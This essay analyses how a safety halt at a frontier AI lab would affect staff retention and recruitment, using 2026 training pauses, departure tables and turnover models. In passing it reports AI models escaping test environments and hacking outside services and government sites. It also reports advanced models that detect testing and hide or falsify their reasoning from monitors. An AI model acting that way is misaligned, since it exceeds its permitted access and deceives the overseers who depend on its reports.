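In one respect the Google case probably makes a halt look safer than it would be, because few companies were bidding for people who could build chatbots in 2021. De Freitas and Shazeer had to start a company to keep working on them outside Google, and more than a year passed before it raised $150 million. In 2025 a single researcher could get an offer of that size from Meta. Two people left Google even though leaving was hard, so a halted lab should now expect to lose more than two.

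A halted lab would have to ask its pretraining leads to stay, work on what it allows, and accept that it can't say when the rest will resume. Pichai's request to the pair was close to this, and both refused even though he was offering to let them keep training.

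## Did researchers leave the labs that slowed down in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI twice told some of its researchers to stop and wait, and Anthropic did so once. No public report names anyone who left either lab because of a pause. These cases are closer to a safety halt than the LaMDA and Llama cases, since leading labs stopped frontier training. But all three stops were much milder than an open-ended halt.

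### OpenAI in August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately paused frontier model inference (running trained models), which reinforcement learning (RL) depends on, for any job on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each job separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused RL on its newest models for two weeks.

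Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products continued. On August 18 the largest planned RL run was still on hold, and so were many jobs involving Astra, the model with the alarming hacking skills. The first jobs OpenAI moved to its more secure systems were for safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend), so the safety researchers probably got back to normal sooner than the people scaling up models.

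OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. It estimated that monitoring, which will continue after the pause, uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it covers. Researchers who choose employers partly for their computing power might count that against OpenAI, unless rivals have to adopt similar monitoring.

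The company announced the two-week RL pause only after it ended, so rivals had little chance to use it in recruiting while it lasted.

### OpenAI in September

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written digest of a story in The Verge, reports that the company halted all training, evaluation and tool use involving its top models from September 20, after one of them escaped its isolated test environment and reached the internet. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had searched federal government websites and done things nobody had asked for.

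KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, also reports that the AI evaluator Transluce saw agents try and fail to hack a Department of Education website. The agents appeared to come from OpenAI, which has not confirmed this. According to the story, OpenAI decided to pause training a few hours after the September 25 disclosure. If both dates are right, OpenAI had stopped work on some models days before it told the public.

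OpenAI gave no date for restarting. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. For the people who train OpenAI's strongest models, this was the closest any leading lab came to a halt in 2026. But they had good reason to expect the work to resume soon, and it presumably had by November 18, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

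### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage that matters most to the people who would be hardest to replace. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage from Dario Amodei's essay in which he explains that the company mainly wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

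Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated with its forecasting model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei and the forecast could both be right, because he was describing companies' race to finish their next models, while the forecast was about how soon AI becomes dangerous, which depends on research as well as on any one training run.

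Most of Anthropic's researchers could therefore carry on, and even the pretraining staff may have lost little. The LessWrong commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside would expose the pause if it were a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic was also in a strong position when it paused. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

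*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some model launches and will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones. During that wait, some of its researchers will work with weaker models than the company's newest.

Anthropic's decision to move staff into safety work is a better test of how people react to losing frontier work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. The company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

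A pretraining engineer whom Anthropic reassigned is in some ways like a researcher at a lab that halted frontier training, with new work and no date for returning to the old work. But the engineer still works for a company that trains frontier models and might go back to that job. Nolan's article names nobody who resigned over the change, but if Anthropic mostly moved volunteers, it moved the people least likely to object.

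Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the news, to close at $106.45, whereas they would probably fall after an open-ended halt. Employees held about 1.03 billion unvested restricted units at the time of the share sale, so the gain of $14.57 per unit added $15 billion, or about $2.8 million per employee, to what they would lose by resigning.

Investors may not have been rewarding the delay. Nolan notes that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though the company has not confirmed this. Investors also had little reason to worry about waiting six weeks for a model they still expected.

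### Who left, and where they went

The table lists publicly reported departures from OpenAI and Anthropic around the time of the pauses and, for comparison, two from Meta, which did not announce a pause.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Left | Went to | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to mid-July | At least 11 senior people, including Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | OpenAI | Meta, in the case of three who ran the Stargate computing project | Health, in Fidji Simo's case |
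| August | Barret Zoph | OpenAI | Google | None reported |
| August | Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta | None reported |
| August 14 | Jiahui Yu | Meta | A new company | Wanted to work on something important that few people were exploring |
| September 8 | A researcher | Anthropic | Not reported | Fear that labs were racing to build something they could not control |
| September 9 | Andrew Tulloch | Meta | Reportedly Anthropic | None given |
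| November 3 | Xi Yin, a theoretical physicist | OpenAI | Not announced | Wanted to explore new directions |
| November, reported on the 25th | Ruochen Wang, who led work on ChatGPT's voice mode | OpenAI | China, possibly Tencent | None reported |

The table leaves out three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October for mishandling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

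Metz and Zoph are the researchers most likely to have left because of a pause. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) appeared six days after OpenAI described its slowdown. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, places both departures in August and does not connect either to the pause.

Both had returned to OpenAI only in January, and they had now changed employers three times in about two years. When OpenAI hired them back from Thinking Machines, Simo said it had been working on the hires for several weeks. If Meta took as long to hire Metz, their talks would have begun around late July, about when OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face hack. So the pause might have hurried the decision or played no part in it.

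OpenAI was losing senior people well before it paused anything. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 departures between April and July 13, or about three a month. The table lists only four from the beginning of August to late November. The earlier count includes business executives, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that departures sped up after the pauses.

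Some of those earlier exits are better evidence of the risk of a halt than anything that happened during the pauses. In the months before July, OpenAI shrank or closed what it regarded as side projects, including video generation, hardware and AI for science. Bill Peebles, who led its video model Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, both left. 智东西 interprets the departures as a result of the reorganization. A pretraining lead at a halted lab would be in a similar position, but rivals would probably bid much harder for someone who can pretrain a frontier model.

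Meta also lost researchers, though it was still scaling up. 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业* (2026) notes that Yu was one of 11 key people Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced the superintelligence lab in July 2025, and that Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had recruited from Apple, had left as well. Google lost Jeff Dean and three colleagues in August too. So OpenAI did not obviously do worse that month than two rivals that had not announced a pause.

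Tulloch's case also shows how hard it is to match a departure to an event. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. Researchers at a paused lab may also wait to see a model finished. If they do, a pause that delays a launch could briefly reduce resignations, and more people would leave once the model was out. After an open-ended halt, there would be no launch to wait for.

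The departures in November came during a bad month for OpenAI. 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职* (2026) ties the low morale there to GPT-6.2's poor reception, the company's finances and its rivals' successes, and does not mention the pauses as a cause. Part of its evidence is hearsay, a widely shared post relaying a friend's account of a miserable atmosphere. But if the delays to frontier research made GPT-6.2 worse, the pauses may have been an indirect cause for some people who left because OpenAI was falling behind.

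### Did staff want to slow down?

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories, who included the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted an option to slow everyone down. They were not asking their own employers to stop alone, which the statement says is hard because of competitive pressure. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the plan "works only if it is done internationally".

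OpenAI's leaders were also preparing their staff for a slowdown. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 6 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told an all-hands meeting that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. That followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, so the open discontent in September was mostly about labs moving too fast.

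Press coverage of the pauses doesn't quote any employee who resented them. Perhaps few did, but complaining would have been awkward. An OpenAI engineer who told a reporter that the September pause was a waste of time would have done so days after the company admitted that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. A resentful employee could more easily have talked to a recruiter.

### What rivals did in the meantime

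Meta kept spending and hiring. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes Metz's hiring as part of a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion on AI development in the United States. On September 8, two days after Pachocki's appeal, Meta launched an agent that can send emails and shop online for its users. But there are no reports that Meta or any other rival told recruits they could keep training while OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped.

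Other rivals talked about slowing down too. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's first call for pacing on the day it appeared, September 12. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against slowing two days earlier. Parekh does not list Zuckerberg among the supporters. Public support did not oblige any lab to stop a training run, but it may have made researchers less tempted to move. When OpenAI stopped work on its top models eight days later, its staff could reasonably think that other labs might soon do the same.

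On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, signed, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". An Anthropic researcher impatient to train bigger models could take that as a sign that OpenAI would still offer that work.

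### How little a few weeks can reveal

Even if the pauses had made people much more likely to resign, few resignations would have shown up so soon. A lab with 20 pretraining leads that normally loses 13% of them a year, about the rate for star researchers at leading labs, would lose 2.6 leads in a year and about 0.3 in six weeks. If a pause doubled the rate, the lab would lose about 0.6 in six weeks.

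The chance of losing nobody in six weeks would be about 74% at the normal rate and 55% at double that rate, so an observer who saw no departures could barely tell the two rates apart. If the pause made leads ten times as likely to leave, the lab would expect to lose three, and the chance of losing nobody would fall to about 5%. The 2026 pauses are therefore some evidence against an immediate rush to leave, though OpenAI's were shorter than six weeks. They are almost no evidence against a steady loss over a year or two.

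Other events would have made even a clear change hard to interpret. OpenAI's pauses followed alarming incidents, so someone who quit in October might have been reacting to the incidents, the way the company handled them or the lost work. Anthropic's delay came 11 days after its shares began trading, when many employees were still waiting for permission to sell more of their stock.

Journalists also report only some departures, often late. They follow co-founders and people who have appeared on stage at product launches, while an engineer who keeps a huge training run going can change jobs without any press. DeepTech, the Chinese outlet that broke the news about Wang, could say only that the departure was recent. Someone who decided on November 30 to leave Anthropic would probably not appear in the news until 2027.

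## Would a safety halt keep or attract safety-minded staff?

In the late summer and fall of 2026, at least four researchers publicly left frontier labs because they thought the companies were moving too fast. If a lack of caution drives such people away, a halt might keep them and attract others like them. But this would help the lab much less if none of them could replace the pretraining leads it lost.

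### How a safety practice wins recruits

Dario Amodei has built much of Anthropic's strategy on the idea that caution attracts talent. Amodei calls the result a "Race to the Top", and it works roughly like this:

1. A lab adopts a responsible practice that its rivals lack, such as publishing detailed analyses of the risks of its models.
2. Some candidates with several offers choose that lab because of the practice.
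3. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so.
4. Once a few candidates have done this, those companies become more interested in adopting the practice themselves.

Rivals don't need to care about safety to copy a practice that attracts recruits. Suppose a rival loses ten candidates a year because it lacks the practice, and would have paid an extra $5 million to hire each one. Adopting the practice would then be worth $50 million a year to the rival, more than the $20 million it would cost. A halt is far more expensive to copy. If it cost the rival $10 billion a year, the rival would have to be losing 2,000 such candidates a year to justify it. So a halt could win recruits for the lab that made it without persuading anyone else to stop.

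Amodei also thinks the mechanism works best for the leading company, though a footnote adds that it still works to some extent for others. A lab that halted while in the lead would strongly attract candidates at first, but presumably less so as rivals overtook it.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini is an example of the second and third steps. In *Career Update*, he wrote that getting papers approved at Google DeepMind had become so difficult that he could no longer effectively do the work he thought most important. He suggested improvements to his Google colleagues and left for Anthropic in 2025. The fourth step does not seem to have followed, since the Financial Times reported stricter publication rules at DeepMind that April. Carlini also moved to a lab that was training frontier models, so his choice is weak evidence about how researchers would respond to a lab that had stopped.

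### Who left because their lab was not careful enough?

The first large exit of this kind created Anthropic. Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 after disagreeing with its leaders about safety. Some of OpenAI's alignment researchers stayed, so the description of Ben Mann leaving "with the entire safety team" in the notes to a podcast, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars*, is an exaggeration. Mann was also one of the architects of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, so the group included people who knew how to train frontier models.

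The next wave of departures came in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", as Fortune recounts, and joined Anthropic. Sutskever made no such complaint in public and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, so his exit may not have been a protest.

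Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and not on the Superalignment team, had resigned a month earlier. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI were left. He was not a neutral source, but if he was right, the group lost nearly half its members within months. Leading teams usually lose 11% to 14% of their most sought-after people in a year.

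| When | Who | Role | Stated reason | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2020 | Dario Amodei, Ben Mann and others | Research and safety staff at OpenAI | Disagreed with its leaders about safety | Founded Anthropic |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher at OpenAI | No longer trusted it to act responsibly with very advanced AI | Later founded the AI Futures Project |
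| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | No public complaint | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | Safety came second to products | Anthropic |
| Late August 2026 | Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Competition makes every lab neglect safety | METR |
| September 8, 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic | Labs are racing to build AI that improves itself | Left the industry |
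| September 13, 2026 | Josh Engels | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind | Nobody is in control of the risks | METR |
| Early October 2026 | David Robinson | Led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI takes too little care between launches | Not reported |

Coxon's resignation drew the most attention. He had researched pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

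Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He quit after four months, two months before they would have begun to vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in AI.

Coxon worried that the pressure to race would eventually force Anthropic to take greater risks. He did not accuse it of cutting corners, and eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED it was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies. A halt would take a lab out of the race, so it would answer his complaint better than any new safety policy could. But he has not said that he would have stayed if Anthropic had stopped, and according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he is leaving the industry altogether.

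Engels turned down job offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, the nonprofit evaluator, according to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. He had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. In 2024 someone dissatisfied with OpenAI could move to Anthropic, as Leike did. By September 2026 Coxon had made that move and then left Anthropic too, and Engels had turned Anthropic down. None of the four who left in 2026 is known to have joined another frontier lab. A halted lab would give people like them a new option, which is probably the best argument that a halt would attract staff.

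Safety researchers might not take a job at a halted lab. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that the public can't see what happens inside the labs and that independent checks would change the companies' incentives. He could not provide such checks as an employee of a lab, even a halted one. METR can also offer researchers something a halted lab could not, since Yicai reports that METR has access to the strongest internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for testing. A halted lab would pay much better, but its models would be getting older.

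Other people left over things a halt would not have changed. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a resignation over Google's deal with the Pentagon, which the writer thought left the military free to use Google's AI in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril" but did not explain exactly why, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

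Robinson objected to how OpenAI works. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports his argument that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI could do that while still training new models, so it might have kept him by working more slowly and carefully, without halting training.

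Labs also lose safety-minded people by firing them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October, and they say the company punished them for speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's phrase "breach of trust". Whoever is right, a lab that had halted would presumably have fewer such disputes, because its leaders and its most worried employees would agree about the main decision.

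OpenAI kept releasing stronger models after losing about half of its long-term safety group in 2024, so those losses evidently did little to slow it down. The 2020 departures hurt OpenAI much more, because some of the people who left could train frontier models themselves, and their exit gave OpenAI its strongest rival.

### How many employees want a slowdown?

The four people who resigned in 2026 are a tiny share of the labs' staff. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employee statement of July 2026, is the best available measure of how many colleagues share their worries. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of July 28, for which Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures by its headcount on LinkedIn.

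| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The Google figure is probably too high, because the signatures came from across Google, including its cloud business, while the headcount covers only DeepMind. All three shares also rose a little afterwards, as the *Pacing the Frontier* list grew from 1,134 names in a July 28 copy to 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

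The share of staff who signed is three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, which fits Anthropic's reputation for hiring people who worry about AI. But more than 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed by then. Many of them work in sales or operations and may never have thought hard about the question. Senior people signed more often, and Mowshowitz thinks the organizers focused on them.

The statement's signatories asked for tools to pace AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they explicitly accepted that no lab was in a position to slow down alone. Someone who signed for that reason might see a unilateral halt as a mistake.

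The signatories' personal comments vary widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, was proud to sign but wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". The Decoder concluded that the signatories don't agree with each other.

Signing was also fairly safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Amodei signed it, and four months later he called stopping AI development undesirable. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have worried about how their managers or later employers would react.

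By November, some employees wanted more than the statement had asked for. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

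This is better evidence of demand for a halt than the statement is, but it doesn't show how much demand there is. Two dozen people is about 0.15% of the two companies' combined staff, and people who want training to stop have more reason to talk to a reporter. The article also doesn't distinguish between employees who want every company to stop and those who would want their own to stop first.

### Would they stay through a halt?

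Signing a statement costs an employee almost nothing, but staying through a halt could cost the average Anthropic employee about $8 million, if their $16 million in unvested units lost half its value and a rival offered to replace the full amount. The employee would be giving up that money for a halt that executives might reverse.

Researchers who agree about the danger don't all make the same choice, either. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, made similar points, and both men stayed. Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

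Many safety-minded people at Anthropic think the world is safer if a careful lab is at the frontier. As Coxon described it, they believe no rival will act as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Hiring and departures have probably selected for this view, because people who reject it have less reason to apply and some who stop believing it leave. After a halt, these employees might feel that the lab had left the frontier to OpenAI and Meta. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm, and if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. A unilateral halt would remove the first problem but leave them with the second.

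How they reacted would depend partly on why the lab halted. A careful lab has a reason to build a dangerous technology first if it can make that technology safer than others would. If the lab concludes that it can't make its next model safe, that reason no longer applies, though staying close to the frontier might still help it influence rivals. More of these employees would therefore probably accept a halt if the lab showed them evidence that it could not control the next model than if it halted mainly to set an example.

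Safety researchers would also worry that a halt would limit what they could study, because some of the hardest problems have become worse as models have improved. Coxon told Axios that models that can tell they are being tested are now "just a daily fact" of the work. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. A lab whose best model was two years old might miss the next problem of this kind.

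The work itself would give safety researchers a reason to join a lab for at least the first year of a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far stronger than anything the public can use, and neither knows how to control them reliably. A safety researcher who joined either company on the first day of a halt would have plenty of unsolved problems and better models to study than almost anyone outside the frontier labs.

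### Could safety staff replace the people who left?

Safety researchers hired during a halt would mostly lack the skills needed to restart frontier training. Joshua Engels, for example, worked on alignment stress testing and on the science of post-training, the stages after pretraining, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. That experience is valuable, but it is very different from keeping a pretraining run going on tens of thousands of chips. A good safety researcher could learn to do that, but probably only by working on large runs, which a halt would rule out. The lab might hire 50 excellent safety researchers and not notice the missing skills until it tried to restart.

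However, some safety-minded staff can also train frontier models. Coxon was one of them, as were some of Anthropic's founders. At least five OpenAI signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had pretraining in their job titles, including the lead for pretraining systems and the technical lead for pretraining data. Another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder. Most of Anthropic's signatories gave no title or a generic one, so the pretraining staff among them cannot be counted in the same way.

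To see roughly how much this overlap matters, suppose the halted lab has 20 pretraining leads. If they signed at the same rate as the rest of Anthropic, two of them would have signed. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", so the number could be much higher, perhaps ten. If half of the signatories would stay through a long halt out of conviction, the lab would keep between one and five leads that way. Others might stay for money or friends, or because they dislike the alternatives.

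Safe Superintelligence, the startup that Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is the closest thing to a test of whether safety-minded staff will work at a lab that sells nothing. It said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, and promised to shield its work from commercial pressure. It had only about 20 employees in spring 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Meta tried to buy it that year, and Sutskever refused.

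A few very good researchers will join a lab with no products and a mission to build AI safely, as they did at Safe Superintelligence. But that company was still trying to build stronger AI, and its employees' shares could be worth a fortune if it succeeded. A lab that halted would have far more money and much better models than Safe Superintelligence, but it could not promise recruits that they would ever get to build superintelligence. Even with that promise, Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta a few months after it was valued at $32 billion.

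## How do the length of a halt and rivals' choices change the answer?

A lab would lose far fewer people in a six-week halt than in a two-year one, even if researchers were equally likely to resign in any given week of either. Ordinary staff turnover gives a baseline for estimating the difference.

### How losses grow with time

Start with SignalFire's estimate that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stay for at least two years. If people leave at a steady rate, the share still there after one year is the square root of 0.8, or 89.4%, so about 10.6% leave each year. Suppose a halt makes people leave *m* times as fast as usual. After *t* years:

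*share lost = 1 − 0.8^(m × t/2)*

| Length of the halt | Normal rate (m = 1) | Double (m = 2) | Five times (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Six months | 5.4% | 10.6% | 24% |
| One year | 10.6% | 20% | 43% |
| Two years | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| Five years | 43% | 67% | 94% |

The doubling is an assumption, since nobody has measured how an open-ended halt affects resignations. It is plausible because the founding staff of Thinking Machines left about twice as fast as the stars of leading teams, though that company's problems were different.

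The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant throughout the halt, which it probably wouldn't. In a short pause, people have good reason to wait. The pretraining lead in the earlier example had $30 million in unvested shares and valued access to large training runs at $10 million over four years. If that value is spread evenly, losing access for six weeks would cost the lead about $290,000, and losing it for a year would cost $2.5 million. Few people would give up $30 million in shares to avoid losing $290,000, so *m* might be close to 1 for a pause that everyone expects to end on time.

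But if the lead thinks there is a 10% chance that the pause will become permanent, the expected loss rises to about $1.3 million. That worry is reasonable, because scientists have extended a short pause before. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

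Differences in how likely people are to leave would have the opposite effect, making losses heaviest at the start. Suppose eight of a lab's 20 pretraining leads each have a 50% chance of leaving in any year of a halt, and the other twelve have a 10% chance. The lab would lose about five leads in the first year, three in the second and two in the third, as fewer of those most likely to leave remained.

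### When a few exits set off many

The formula treats each resignation as independent of the others, but a researcher whose closest colleagues have left has less reason to stay. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models choices like this, in which each person's costs and benefits depend on what others do. A person's threshold is the number of people who must act before that person will.

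Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. In this crowd, all 100 end up rioting. If the person who would join after one rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone, even though the crowd is almost identical.

Granovetter lists strikes and migration among the choices the model could describe, and resignations seem to fit as well. Suppose the 20 pretraining leads at a halted lab have these thresholds:

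- Two will leave whatever anyone else does.
- Three will leave once two people have gone.
- Four will leave once five have gone.
- Five will leave once nine have gone.
- Six will stay regardless.

After the first two leads depart, three more follow, then four, then five, for a total of 14. But if one of the three would wait until five had gone, only two would follow the first two. Departures would stop at four, and the lab would keep ten more leads.

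The length of the halt matters here too, because people need time to see a colleague leave, find a job and give notice. If each wave takes two months, a six-week pause would end before the first two leads left. The lab would lose nine leads in a six-month halt and all 14 in an eight-month halt.

A lab would struggle to predict which of these outcomes it faced, because a staff survey showing that most leads were fairly content would fit either 4 departures or 14. Granovetter also warns against inferring people's attitudes from what a group does. If 14 leads left, the press would probably report that they had rejected the halt, although only two disliked it enough to leave unprompted.

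This simple version of the model counts only how many people have left, but who has left often matters more. Adler and Pritzel followed John Jumper out of Google within days, and they might not have followed five people they barely knew. Nobody has measured AI researchers' thresholds either, so the example shows only that a sudden collapse is possible.

### The weekend OpenAI's staff threatened to quit

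A frontier lab has come close to such a collapse once. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had promised to hire anyone who came. Other companies were recruiting too, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match researchers' pay. By Wednesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back.

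Signing the letter was risky for the first few people and nearly safe for the seven hundredth, which is the pattern Granovetter describes. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressured to sign.

But threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. Fortune (2023) reports that staff had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Microsoft's offer was only verbal, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would make up for their lost equity. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, citing Business Insider. So the letter is good evidence that almost an entire staff can threaten to leave together within three days, but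 weak evidence that they would have left.

Staff who disliked a halt could use the same tactic and threaten to leave unless training resumed. If investors backed them, as they backed OpenAI's staff in 2023, the most likely result might be a short halt rather than mass departures. Shareholders would again have a financial reason to support the threat, because the shares would probably recover once training restarted.

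A halt would differ from the Altman affair in ways that make such a revolt less likely. OpenAI's board acted against a popular chief executive, so the staff had a leader to rally around and could follow him to Microsoft. If a popular chief executive announced the halt and explained the danger, its opponents might have no obvious leader, and safety-minded staff would presumably refuse to sign a letter threatening to quit. Microsoft could also plausibly absorb OpenAI's 770 people, whereas no rival is likely to offer jobs to all 5,300 at Anthropic. However, a rival could easily hire 20 pretraining leads.

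### Scientists whose research governments restricted

AI labs have so far stopped only for weeks, but other scientists have worked under restrictions for years. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. Private and state money remained legal, and in November 2004 Californians voted to spend about $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years. American stem-cell scientists were therefore a little like researchers at a halted lab, because their main funder had limited its support while a well-funded alternative was hiring.

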